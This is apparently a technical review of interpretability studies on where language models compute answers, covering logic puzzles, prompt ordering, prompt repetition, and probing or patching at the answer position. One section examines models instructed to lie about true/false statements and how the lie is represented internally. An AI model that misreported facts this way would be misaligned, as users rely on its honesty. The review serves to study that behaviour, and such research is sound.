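With all four groups free, the models favor K almost as strongly as usual, and removing any one group eliminates most of that preference. The Mistral-7B result also supports the division between positions, because each group was free only at the position listed for it above, except one rule-locating head, which was also free at the colon. In Gemma-2-9B, all 13 heads were free from the queried letter through the colon. The MLPs ran normally in both models, so these results do not establish that attention alone can produce the answer.

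Hong and colleagues ran two further experiments to test what information the heads use. In one, they swapped the order of the two rules, which moves the rule about M but leaves the answer unchanged. Patching in keys from the swapped prompt should make the rule-locating heads locate the wrong rule, and patching those heads' keys did the most damage.

Making K false and L true changes the correct first token from K to L. In Mistral-7B, patching the keys at the fact tokens for the group containing the layer-16 fact-processing heads moved the answer about 0.34 of the way, much further than for any other group. Patching the decision heads' keys at the same tokens did little, but patching the query vector of one decision head at the colon gave a score of about 0.28. So the decision heads apparently get the outcome from the hidden state at the colon, not by reading the truth values from the facts.

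### Locating a premise and evaluating it

Locating a premise means identifying K and L as the letters that matter for M, and evaluating it means using their truth values to work out what follows. The prompt helps separate these two steps because it gives the rules before the facts. The hidden state at the end of "K or L implies M" therefore cannot depend on whether K is true, so the rule-locating heads can use it to identify which premises matter, but not which of them is true.

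The sufficiency test is stronger evidence about locating the rule than about evaluating it. It measures whether K scores higher than V, so a model that found the right rule but couldn't tell K from L might still pass. The evidence that evaluation happens at the colon comes mainly from exchanging the facts, which had only partial effects.

On this evidence, the queried letter holds an intermediate result that the answer depends on, but that result is which rule applies, not whether the answer is true or false. Hong and colleagues call this "lazy" reasoning because the circuit mostly becomes active only after the question. Similarly, in mental arithmetic, much of what earlier positions could compute appears unnecessary.

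However, their main experiment cannot rule out computation at earlier tokens. Changing M to W in the question leaves every state before that letter the same, so patching those states would have no effect even if they already contained both conclusions. The model must do some preparation at the positions in the facts, since by layer 16 the keys there reflect which letter is true. Hong and colleagues also concede that the lower layers may have done considerable processing of the rules and facts. Training a probe for the truth of M at the last full stop before the question would directly test whether the state there already contains the conclusion.

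The same four groups appear in Gemma-2-27B, although limited computing power made that analysis less complete. For the two smaller models, Hong and colleagues used only "or" rules, so evaluating a rule only required finding a true premise. The 27B model also handled "and". If K is true and L is false, changing "or" to "and" changes the correct first token from K to L, because the false premise now determines the answer. Two heads in layer 23 attend to the word "and" or "or" and strongly influence the decision heads. Some fact-processing heads also affect the output directly, bypassing the decision heads. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads that read facts sit in earlier layers than heads that select a premise, which offers some further support for separate stages.

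A small model trained only on such puzzles does more of the computation at the queried letter. Hong and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer without MLPs on longer versions of the problem. When the question was about the chain without "and" or "or", a probe at the queried letter after layer 2 predicted the first token of the answer with over 97% accuracy. The last position then put over 90% of its layer-3 attention on that letter. For questions about the other chain, it put less than 5% there and computed the answer from the rules and facts.

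They also found a direction in the hidden state at the queried letter that controls this choice. When they added it during a question about the "and" or "or" chain, over 95% of the last position's attention went to the queried letter. But the model still failed to name the right first letter for the simple chain in more than 90% of cases, presumably because the queried letter held no such result. The signal that controls where the model reads is therefore separate from the result it reads.

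### When the expression comes after the facts

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, criticise the earlier work for covering only implications. Their prompts use eleven kinds of logical rule and require a one-word answer, True or False. In a prompt such as "K is True, L is False, M = (¬K or ¬L). M is", where ¬ means "not", the facts come first and there is only one conclusion to draw, so the model can evaluate the expression as soon as it ends.

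The researchers changed a fact so that the correct answer flipped, then patched in states from the original prompt. Patching had the largest effect at the truth values in the facts in the early layers, at the last token of the expression in the middle layers, and at the last token of the query in the late layers. The same pattern appeared in two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, in Llama-3.1-8B and in Mistral-7B, on prompts that each model answered correctly both before and after the change.

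An earlier position can therefore carry information that a true/false answer depends on, even when the model has to infer the answer. But as with the city names, the end of the expression might hold the finished value of M or only the value of L for later use. The facts also kept some influence in the late layers, and this influence tended to be stronger for harder rules (a correlation of 0.449). This suggests that on hard problems, later positions keep using the facts directly instead of relying on a result stored at the end of the expression.

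When the expression comes before the facts, its last token cannot contain the result. With this order, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 74.2% and Llama's from 63.9% to 60.3%, while Mistral's rose slightly, from 65.1% to 66.7%. Qwen3's drop is consistent with early evaluation of the expression being helpful, but the new order may also make the prompt harder for other reasons.

### A chain the model has written itself

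Written reasoning also places intermediate steps at earlier positions, but in the form of text. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs to decide whether one letter follows from another. A prompt gives five implications in random order, followed by a query:

> C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E | A>F

The model first writes the chain in order, "A>B,B>C,C>D,D>E,E>F", then a dash, then 1 if the query follows or 0 if it does not. It makes the final decision at the dash. In layer 1, attention copies F, the end of the query, to the dash's position. In layer 2, attention from the dash compares F with the conclusions of the written implications. Because the chain starts at A and each step follows from the one before, finding F among the conclusions is enough to answer 1.

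The written steps already show what follows from A, so the model only has to match a letter at the dash. Writing the steps out also allows a longer computation than two layers could do in a single pass. In the Chicago prompt, by contrast, any truth value at the full stop is one the model has computed but not written.

The account of this last step rests on attention patterns and decoded states, without interventions. F ranked only third among the tokens Maltoni and Ferrara decoded at the dash. One training run also supports the account. After 50 epochs, the model wrote every chain correctly but gave the right verdict only 54.7% of the time, little better than guessing, and the attention pattern for the final check had not yet formed. Correct intermediate steps at earlier positions therefore don't help the model reach the right verdict until it has learned to attend to them.

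Maltoni and Ferrara trained a model to output only the 1 or 0. Even with six layers and 150,000 examples, it memorised the training examples and performed at chance on new ones. Six layers should be enough to follow five implications internally, so the failure may come from the training signal rather than the architecture.

A related task shows that a small transformer can learn to reason through several steps without writing them down. The prompt lists the links of a tree in random order and then names a leaf and the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the leaf. It often has to work out the whole path before writing the first step, because a wrong turn at the root leads to the wrong branch. Maltoni and Ferrara confirmed an earlier finding by Brinkmann and colleagues that a six-layer model traces the path backwards from the leaf, layer by layer, at the last prompt token.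 For paths too long to trace this way, Brinkmann and colleagues found evidence that other prompt positions, often those of punctuation marks, hold partial paths computed in parallel, which the model merges in its last layers, though it is still unclear how.

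## Asking the question before or after the text

In the logic puzzles, most of the relevant attention heads became active only once a letter appeared in the question. This is partly because tokens in a text cannot attend to a question that follows them, so any computation specific to the question has to happen at the question's tokens and the few after it.

### One statement, two questions

Suppose the prompt gives the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and then asks either "Is this true?" or "Is this about Europe?" The first question requires comparing Chicago's real country with Canada, while the second only requires knowing which continent the places are on. Up to the full stop, the hidden states in the two prompts are identical in every layer. By then the model may have worked out the truth value, the continent, both or neither, but the question cannot have influenced which.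 If the prompt asks about Europe and the model hasn't yet worked out the continent, it has to do so at "Europe", at the question mark or at the answer position.

When the question comes first, the model can attend to "Is this about Europe?" while processing "Canada", so it can look up the continent there and skip the comparison with Chicago. But it then processes the question's tokens without the statement, and at the answer position it has to retrieve the question from further back. The causal mask alone doesn't make either order better, since the model can always use the first part when processing the second. Which order gives better answers depends on what models have learned to do with each.

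*Ask Twice, Look Twice* demonstrates the effect of the mask in vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and process them in one sequence with the text. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B two questions about the same picture of a living room, one about the sport on the television and the other about the cat. With the image first, the states at the image tokens were the same for both questions in every layer, as they must be under the mask. With the question first, the cosine similarity between the states for the two questions fell to 0.825 by the last layer (a value of 1 means the vectors point the same way).

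### Which order works better

In the experiments, the question helped more when it came after the image, even though putting it first lets the model use the question while processing the image. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on three benchmarks. Each group in NaturalBench combines two images with two questions and counts as correct only if all four answers are right. POPE consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Winoground tests whether a model can match pictures to captions that use the same words in a different order.

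| Order of the prompt | NaturalBench, single answers | NaturalBench, groups | POPE | Winoground, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 75.3% | 27.0% | 87.0% | 22.3% |
| Image, question | 79.2% | 35.1% | 89.1% | 31.8% |
| Question, image, question | 79.0% | 35.0% | 88.4% | 37.5% |
| Image, question, image, question | 80.4% | 37.4% | 88.9% | 40.3% |

POPE is the closest of the three benchmarks to a true/false decision, and the order matters least there for this model, changing the score by about two points. But the older LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to every POPE question when the question came first and scored 50%, against 87.1% when the question came last. Gemma-3-27B showed no significant difference on any of the benchmarks. It is the largest of the five models tested and the only one whose image tokens can all attend to each other, so either property could be the reason.

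Text-only models also do better with the question last. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on reading comprehension with four answer options. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which is nearly what they scored without any passage.

Ok and Lee found evidence against two other explanations for the gap, that the worse order is unfamiliar and that the models forget the options by the end of the passage. If unfamiliarity were the cause, instruction-tuned models should show a larger gap than their base versions, because they have seen more prompts in the usual format. The gaps were almost equal, at 14.1 and 14.7 points, and five solved examples in the worse order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models could also still repeat 94.7% of the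 options exactly at the end of the passage.

Ok and Lee then used two interventions to test whether the option tokens need to attend to the passage. In the better order, they blocked attention from the options to the passage but let the answer position attend to everything. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, which is lower than in the worse order, so the block probably lowers accuracy in other ways too. In the worse order, they replaced the options' states in the middle and late layers with those from the better order. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points, somewhat less than half of the accuracy gap between the two orders. Both results suggest that the model compares the options with the passage partly at the option tokens, before the answer position.

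They conclude that when the options come first, the whole comparison has to happen at the final step. The causal mask doesn't require this, because the passage tokens come after the options and can attend to them. The models seem to make little use of this, possibly because of their training. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* found that repeating the prompt in image-question order gave 37.4% on NaturalBench groups, compared with 35.4% in question-image order, and attributes the difference to the image-first format of the training data. Still, models that can attend in both directions show little gap between passage-first and options-first prompts: 2.3 points for Flan-T5 and near zero for Dream, a language model that generates text by diffusion.

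The gap also grows with the length of the passage. Ok and Lee found gaps of 6 to 7 points for passages of about 70 tokens and more than 20 points for passages of about 200 to 300. None of these experiments compared asking a true/false question before and after a single sentence, and the effect may be much smaller for a statement as short as the one about Chicago.

### Blocking the direct view of the question

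According to *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, performance is worse when the question comes before the image because the answer position attends little to the question. To test this, the researchers used attention knockout on 250 yes/no items, chosen without regard to whether the model got them right. They blocked attention in all 36 layers from the answer position to the question, the image or a random span of the same size.

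| Answer position cannot read | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked (accuracy) | 57.6% | 58.8% |
| The question | +0.4 points | −5.6 points |
| The image | −9.6 points | 0.0 points |
| A random span | +0.4 points | −0.8 points |

When the question comes last, information passes directly from it to the answer position, and this affects some answers. The knockout lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, which is only 14 answers out of 250, and accuracy before the knockout was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The two orders also differ by only three answers on these items, so the knockout is better evidence about the routes information takes than about the accuracy gap.

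The researchers caution that the 5.6 points are not the question's total contribution. The experiment measures only what the direct route adds, because the punctuation and suffix tokens can still act as relays, as described in the first section.

The same caution applies to the zeros in the table. When the question comes last, blocking the image doesn't reduce performance, although the model presumably still needs the image. The question and suffix tokens probably already contain the relevant information from the image and pass it on. When the question comes first, blocking the question doesn't reduce performance either, and the researchers take this to mean that the answer isn't based on the question. But in that order, the image tokens contain information from the question and could be passing it on. In the living-room example, only about 5% of the change that a question caused in the image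 states depended on which question it was, so this indirect effect may be weak.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much information a relay can carry in *Replay Before You Reply*. They placed a block of tokens between a multiple-choice question about an image and the cue "Answer:", and let the cue attend only to that block and itself. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over a cue that could attend only to itself. The blocks of spaces and dots had as many tokens as the image.

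| Model | Normal prompt, nothing blocked | Second copy of the question | Spaces | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.4 | 33.1 | 32.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 39.4 | 20.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.8 | 30.9 | 29.2 | 31.1 |

In some models, then, even a run of spaces can carry nearly all the information needed for the answer. When Zhang and colleagues also blocked the relay tokens from reading the image and the question, accuracy fell to within 4.6 points of the baseline, so the tokens' own content did not explain the earlier accuracy. However, a normal suffix has only a few tokens, and the experiment stopped the answer position from reading the question directly. It therefore does not show how much such tokens carry when the answer position can also read the question.

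Gupta and Gandelsman (2026) provide some evidence from ordinary attention in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*. They patched the final token's state from an image-first run into a question-first run, one layer at a time. Patching before layer 17 recovered few of the answers lost in the question-first order. The final position therefore holds little of what makes the image-first order better in the early layers. It either receives this later from other positions or computes it in the later layers.

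### What a second copy can do

Whether the question or the text comes first, the tokens in the first part can't attend to the second. An obvious remedy is to give the whole prompt twice, for example "The city of Chicago is in Canada. Is this about Europe?" followed by an identical copy. The first "Chicago" can attend only to the words before it. The second can also attend to "Canada" and the question, so the model can start the relevant comparison there. The first copy's states stay the same, but the answer position can attend to both copies. Like other extra positions, the second copy allows more parallel computation, in this case with access to the complete prompt, but doesn't add serial depth.

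Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the prompt on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, without asking them to reason first. Repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened them in none, by a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. For multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger when the options came before the question, as one would expect if repetition helps by letting the model process the options again with the question already in context.

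The largest gain came on a task designed to show the effect, in which the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.3% to 97.3%. The question comes after the first copy of the list but before the second, so the model can use it only when processing the names in the second copy.

When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one. Written reasoning also comes after the complete prompt, and Leviathan and colleagues note that it often begins by restating parts of the question.

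Later the same month, Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reported similar gains on mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately, without written working. One of the two datasets consists of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 46.2% of these with one copy of the problem, 55.1% with two and 59.9% with five. Further copies added almost nothing, and accuracy with 40 was also 59.9%. On competition problems, five copies raised accuracy from 45.2% to 51.2%.

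Weaker models gained much less. GPT-4.1 rose from 15.3% to 16.5% on the arithmetic problems when the prompt contained two copies of each problem, but fell to 14.2% with 40 copies. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to benefit measurably on the competition problems.

These prompts begin with an instruction and ten solved examples, so the model has the task before it reaches the first copy. The repetition therefore can't be helping by clarifying what kind of answer is wanted. But in an expression such as "−65 − (…)", the first −65 can't attend to the bracket because the bracket comes after it, while the −65 in the second copy can attend back to the bracket in the first. One commenter on the post described this as letting the model effectively attend forward.

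### More positions, more question or a second reading

A repeated prompt has more token positions than a single one, puts another copy of the question near the answer, and includes a second copy of the text whose tokens can attend to all of the first. Any of these differences could raise accuracy.

Extra token positions alone don't explain most of these results. Leviathan and colleagues padded prompts with full stops to the length of the repeated version and found no improvement. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, question-first accuracy on NaturalBench groups was about 26.6% with up to 120 padding tokens and 27.0% without them. Opus 4.5 is an exception, because counting from 1 to 300 after a competition problem helped it about as much as repeating the problem. But for Qwen3-235B, five copies of the problem added 4.2 points, while counting added only 1.1, which could be noise.

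When the question originally came first, better access to it explains part of the gain. Restating the question after the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on NaturalBench groups from 27.0% to 35.0%, while a short cue in the same place raised it only to 29.2%, so the content of the question mattered, not just a reminder that there was one. Better access doesn't explain the gain on the list of names, where the question was already at the end of the prompt. Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) also found, in *Asking Again and Again*, that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three question-answering datasets.

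The evidence on vision-language models is mixed. All three models that Zhang and colleagues tested did slightly to clearly worse when the question came both before and after the image than when it came only after. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Qwen3-VL-8B did equally well with the two formats on NaturalBench groups and better with the repeated question on Winoground. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B also did worse with the repeated question in the same paper (19.1% against 27.7%).

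To isolate the effect of the second reading, Zhang and colleagues compared two prompts with the same tokens in different orders. One gave the image twice and then the question twice, and the other alternated the image and the question. Only in the alternating prompt can the second copy of the image attend to the question. All three models did better with the alternating prompt, but by only 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 points.

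They also ran the alternating prompt on 447 visual logic questions with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and blocked the second image from attending to the first image and the question. Accuracy fell from 59.3% to 55.9%, slightly below the 56.8% for a prompt with no second image. The block may have disrupted the model in other ways, but the second image did not help when it could not attend to the earlier prompt. Greenblatt's largest gains come from closed models, in which outside researchers cannot block attention. It is still unknown whether the second copy helps those models with mental arithmetic because it can attend to the first or because it provides more positions to compute in.

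## The answer position, layer by layer

The state at the answer position is little more than the vector for a colon or a formatting token in the first layer, and by the last layer it determines the first word of the answer. Researchers have used probes, lenses and patches to look for the layer in between where it starts to reflect the verdict. Their results are easy to misread because, in most experiments, a statement's truth and the word the model is about to write always vary together.

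### The truth of a statement and the decision to say "True"

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, pulled the two apart by telling models to lie. Each prompt began with an instruction and ended with a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." The truthful version told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, and the deceptive version told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly. A neutral version asked only for an assessment. A model that obeys should answer as follows:

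| Instruction | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful or neutral | "True" | "False" |
| Deceptive | "False" | "True" |

Not every model lied when instructed to. The next table gives the percentage of answers that matched the facts, so a model that followed the instruction should score close to zero in the deceptive columns.

| Model | Affirmative, truthful | Affirmative, deceptive | Negated, truthful | Negated, deceptive |
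|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 10.3 | 92.9 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9 | 15.9 | 95.4 | 44.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5 | 60.2 | 97.0 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 86.4 | 57.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1 | 92.2 | 89.1 | 61.5 |

A model that answers "False" to everything scores 50 on a balanced set, so a score near 50 doesn't show that a model lied half the time. For the first two models in the table, Long and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict the word the instruction called for from the state at the last token before the answer. Under all three instructions, the probes' accuracy rose in the early layers and peaked near layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma. On harder material, such as statements joined by "and" or "or", Llama's peak moved to layer 16.

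Long and colleagues draw two conclusions from this that don't fit together well. They conclude that the model encodes its final decision by the middle layers, but also that the factual signal survives there and that lying comes from a later change in which word gets the highest score. No later change is necessary if layer 14 already holds the decision to say "False" about Tokyo. If a later change does produce the lie, then layer 14 holds the truth of the statement rather than the decision.

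The probes cannot show whether they detect a statement's truth or the word the model is about to write, because the researchers trained a separate probe for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed word is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that finds a direction for truth can reverse its sign and do just as well as one that finds a direction for the coming word. Gemma's answers to negated statements could help separate the two, since it did not follow the deceptive instruction on 44% of them. If a probe still predicted the instructed word in those cases, it would be detecting the truth rather than the word Gemma was about to write.

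A better test is to train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it under the deceptive one. The probe tracks truth if it still classifies the Tokyo statement as true, and it tracks the word the model is about to output if all its classifications reverse. The result may also fall between the two. *Representations in Motion* (2026) reports that the direction separating true from false rotates across the layers when a model is told to lie. If the direction rotated by 90 degrees, the original probe would perform at chance, even though a new probe trained under the deceptive instruction could still separate true from false perfectly.

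Long and colleagues found layers that separate the deceptive instruction from the truthful and neutral ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into thousands of features, only some of which are active at a time. For each instruction, they averaged these features over all statements. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close together in every layer of Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive average moved away sharply between layers 10 and 16. The gap was widest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

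Each average covers both true and false statements, and a model that follows instructions answers "True" to about half of them under either instruction. The answers should therefore largely cancel out, leaving mostly a trace of the instruction. So by layer 16, Llama's answer position holds both the truth of the statement and the instruction to misreport it, which are the two things the model needs to lie. Testing whether it has already combined them would require interventions, which Long and colleagues did not run.

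*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) reports that, on prompts of this kind, replacing the outputs of selected attention heads could fully remove the difference between a model told to lie and one told to be honest, in either direction. It suggests that earlier layers should contain a representation of truth that doesn't depend on the instruction. *Representations in Motion* separates the instruction from the statement's truth more directly, by replacing a head's output in the honest run with the head's average output over many lying runs. This average contains almost no information about whether any particular statement is true. If the replacement changes the answer, the head must be passing on the instruction to lie, and the truth of the statement must reach the answer by another route.

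### When the answer words appear and when one wins

A model has to narrow its vocabulary to "True" and "False" before it can choose between them. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) looked for these two steps in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each prompt contained four solved examples, then a new question with a fixed set of possible answers. One task was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. Another was to classify a text as positive or negative, and two more involved pairs of sentences. At each layer, the researchers used the tuned lens to rank every token in the vocabulary at the answer position.

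The valid options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers, but their order settled much later. On MMLU questions, Pythia's leading option kept changing in the later layers, with some preference for A. On the sentiment task, which has two possible answers like a true/false question, "positive" ranked ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer. If a lens ranks "True" first halfway through a network, the ranking may therefore reflect only the type of question and a default preference for one word.

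Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the layer at which the choice itself settles. They gave four models multiple-choice questions from four datasets, 100 from each, with four options per question and a prompt that ended just before the letter. They then applied the logit lens at every layer and ranked only the four letters against one another. Let $\bar r_\ell$ be the average rank, at layer $\ell$, of the letter the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is where this rank improves most in a single step:

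$$\ell_{\text{HDL}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\left[\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_{\ell}\right]$$

A random order of four letters gives an average rank of 2.5, and a letter that always leads has rank 1. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Lens accuracy before it | Lens accuracy from it on | Final accuracy | Average rank at that layer |
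|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% | 1.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% | 1.01 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% | 1.73 |

Every curve has a steepest step, so every model has such a layer by definition. The evidence is the size of the step and how little its position changes. In Qwen, the final choice goes from ranking no better than random to ranking first almost every time. The layer was the same for all four datasets in Qwen and Mistral, and for three of the four in Llama and Granite. It also stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of options to three or five. Fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on questions from the datasets raised accuracy in most cases. It moved the layer only for the one dataset where Llama's layer had differed, from 23 back to 18.

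"Decision" fits Qwen better than the other models. Llama's final answer had an average rank of 1.52 at layer 18, so another letter was still ahead on at least 17% of the questions. The share would be 17% if the final answer ranked last on all of those questions, and higher otherwise. Llama's accuracy also rises after that layer, which shows that the later layers still change many answers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also observe that the larger models settle on an answer at a smaller fraction of their depth, but the four models come from four developers and differ in many ways besides size.

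### What a lens can miss

Before the hard decision layer, Qwen's lens accuracy is close to the 25% expected from guessing. But the states there could already hold the content of the right option, or its place in the list, in a form that later layers have yet to translate into a letter. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that their measure doesn't count variants such as "b" or "second".

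Their test of other labels suggests that translating a choice into a label matters. With Roman numerals, Qwen's largest step was still at layer 25, but accuracy rose more gradually, from 57% at that layer to 77% at the end, compared with 70% and 72% for letters. The questions were the same, so the difference probably comes from how the model produces the label rather than how it works out the answer. With letters, too, the sharp step may mark where the model turns its choice into a letter, some layers after making that choice.

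Gupta and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Llama-3-8B. They count the first step as complete when the top ranks contain all the valid options and nothing else. On the sentiment task, "neutral" stayed near the top although it was not a valid option, and in one example it still ranked second at layer 28. On MMLU, a lower-case letter sometimes replaced a capital. The transition therefore appeared later with the lens than with patching, although the two methods agreed in the three other models.

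The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers. When Gupta and colleagues applied it to ordinary text, its top guesses in those layers were mostly rare tokens. Nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are rare, so decoding noise would give roughly the same result. With the tuned lens, by contrast, more than 75% of the top guesses in Pythia's first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", and about 80% of those guesses had changed by the final layer.

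Gupta and colleagues tested whether this came from training the tuned lens on text full of such words. They trained another lens in which "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most common early guess. The early states apparently support little more than a guess from word frequency. If "True" outranks "False" there, that may be because "True" is the more common word.

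Individual layers can also push towards one answer whatever the question. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) measured how far each layer's attention output pointed towards "able" or "unable" in a task where either could be right. In a LLaMA model, layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" regardless of the correct answer, and layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 mostly pushed towards "able".

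### Why a late patch works almost by construction

Patching avoids the problem of format, since the model itself interprets the state that the experimenter inserts. But at the answer position it has a weakness of its own. Let $h_T^\ell$ be the state at the answer position $T$ after layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers. The scores $z$ for the next token depend on this state and on what the position can still read from earlier positions in the remaining layers:

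$$z = F_\ell\left(h_T^{\ell},\; C^{>\ell}\right)$$

$C^{>\ell}$ stands for the keys and values of the earlier positions in layers $\ell+1$ to $L$. A patch changes $h_T^\ell$ but not $C^{>\ell}$. If the patch is made after the last layer, no later layer can attend to the earlier positions, so the patched model must give exactly the other run's answer.

Copying the colon's state after layer 40 from the Toronto run of LLaMA-2-13B into the Chicago run makes the model answer TRUE with the same probabilities as in the Toronto run. This happens whether the model first compared the city with the country at the full stop in layer 10 or at the colon in layer 39. If the state is copied after layer 38 instead, the colon could in principle attend to "Chicago" again and restore the answer FALSE, but only two layers remain. A high success rate in late layers is therefore close to guaranteed, and it doesn't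 show that the model makes the decision in those layers.

The earliest layer at which the patch works is more informative. In the lowest layers, the colon's state is nearly the same in both runs, and replacing it changes nothing. Once the patch flips the answer, enough of the difference between the two prompts has reached the answer position that later layers don't undo it. Patching the earlier position where the prompts differ gives a second bound, the last layer at which the answer still depends on information read from that position.

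In a patching experiment, Gupta and colleagues took the answer position's state from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. In late layers, this made the model answer "positive" or "negative", which was bound to happen. In early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. This result is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. It shows that the answer position could still get the valid options from the rest of the prompt after losing everything it had gathered up to that layer.

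At the earliest layer where patching changes the answer, the state might carry the verdict or only the name "Toronto", as at the full stop. Long and colleagues' prompts could be used to separate the truth of a statement from the decision to say "True". The test would pair a false statement under the truthful instruction with a true statement under the deceptive one, so that a model that follows the instructions answers "False" to both. If patching the second state into the first run produces "True", the state carried the truth of the statement without the decision to misreport it. Patching in the last layers has to give "False", so a band of middle layers that gives "True" would be hard to explain in any other way.

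### "Able" or "unable"

Bhattacharyya and Wein gave models sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ____ to run this morning", followed by "Answer:", and asked them to fill the blank with "able" or "unable". Changing "yet" to "so" changes the answer from "unable" to "able". If the verb has a negative meaning, the answers are reversed, as in "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team". The model has to combine the connecting word with the meaning of the verb, much as a model told to lie has to combine the instruction with the truth of the statement. Bhattacharyya and Wein tested LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which have 32 layers each, on 30 hand-checked examples.

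Patching states from one version of a sentence into the other at the word "so" or "yet" changed the answer in the early-to-middle layers but lost its effect in later layers. At the last token, patching the whole state did little in the lower layers and flipped LLaMA's answer around layer 15. The probe results are fairly consistent with this. At the last token, probes on most attention heads after layer 11 predicted the answer accurately, and those on several heads in layers 13 and 14 did so almost perfectly.

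Reversing the verb's meaning with "not" gave similar results to swapping "so" and "yet". This is consistent with the last token holding a finished choice, since changing either the verb's meaning or the connective would then change the answer from about the same layer. The results would also fit if information about both arrived around layer 15 and the model combined it a little later.

Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the higher layers only pass the decision on, because swapping their activations no longer reverses the answer. Replacing the whole state at the last token after the final layer always replaces the answer, so their result can't hold for the whole state, though it can hold for attention outputs, which are what a single layer adds to the state. By the late layers the state already contains the choice, and exchanging one small addition doesn't remove it.

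Three of the measurements in this section come from closely related 32-layer Llama models. Probes for true/false answers were most accurate at layers 14 to 16, patches flipped "able" and "unable" around layer 15, and multiple-choice letters settled at layer 18 when read with the logit lens. The tasks differ, so this order may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the answer position first holds a choice in some internal form and only later as a word.

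### Whether to call a tool

Some models can call external tools, for example to run code, and have to decide at the start of each reply whether to do so. In Qwen3-8B, a special token opens every tool call, so the first token of the reply shows this decision, just as "True" or "False" shows a verdict. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that a single verb can control the decision. The model usually called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They built 500 pairs of prompts that differ only in this verb, kept only the pairs in which the decision changed, and set aside 200 for testing.

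Gong and colleagues then patched states from the "write" run into the "discuss" run. The patch worked at the verb in the lower layers and at the last position in higher layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching the last position produced a tool call in all 200 test pairs. This is more informative than the same result in the final layers, since a third of the network remains, but we can't tell from it alone when the decision formed. To investigate that, they averaged the difference between the two runs at layer 24 and measured how strongly the runs already differed in the same direction at earlier layers. The difference in that direction was near zero for the first fifteen layers, grew modestly after that, and rose sharply in layers 20 to 23. About 78% of the sharp rise came from the MLPs at the answer position and the rest from attention.

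The averaged difference can also be added as a fixed vector. This is a stricter intervention because it doesn't copy over everything else in the other run's state. The table shows how often it changed the decision in Qwen3-8B.

| Requests | Adding the vector caused a call | Subtracting it prevented a call |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
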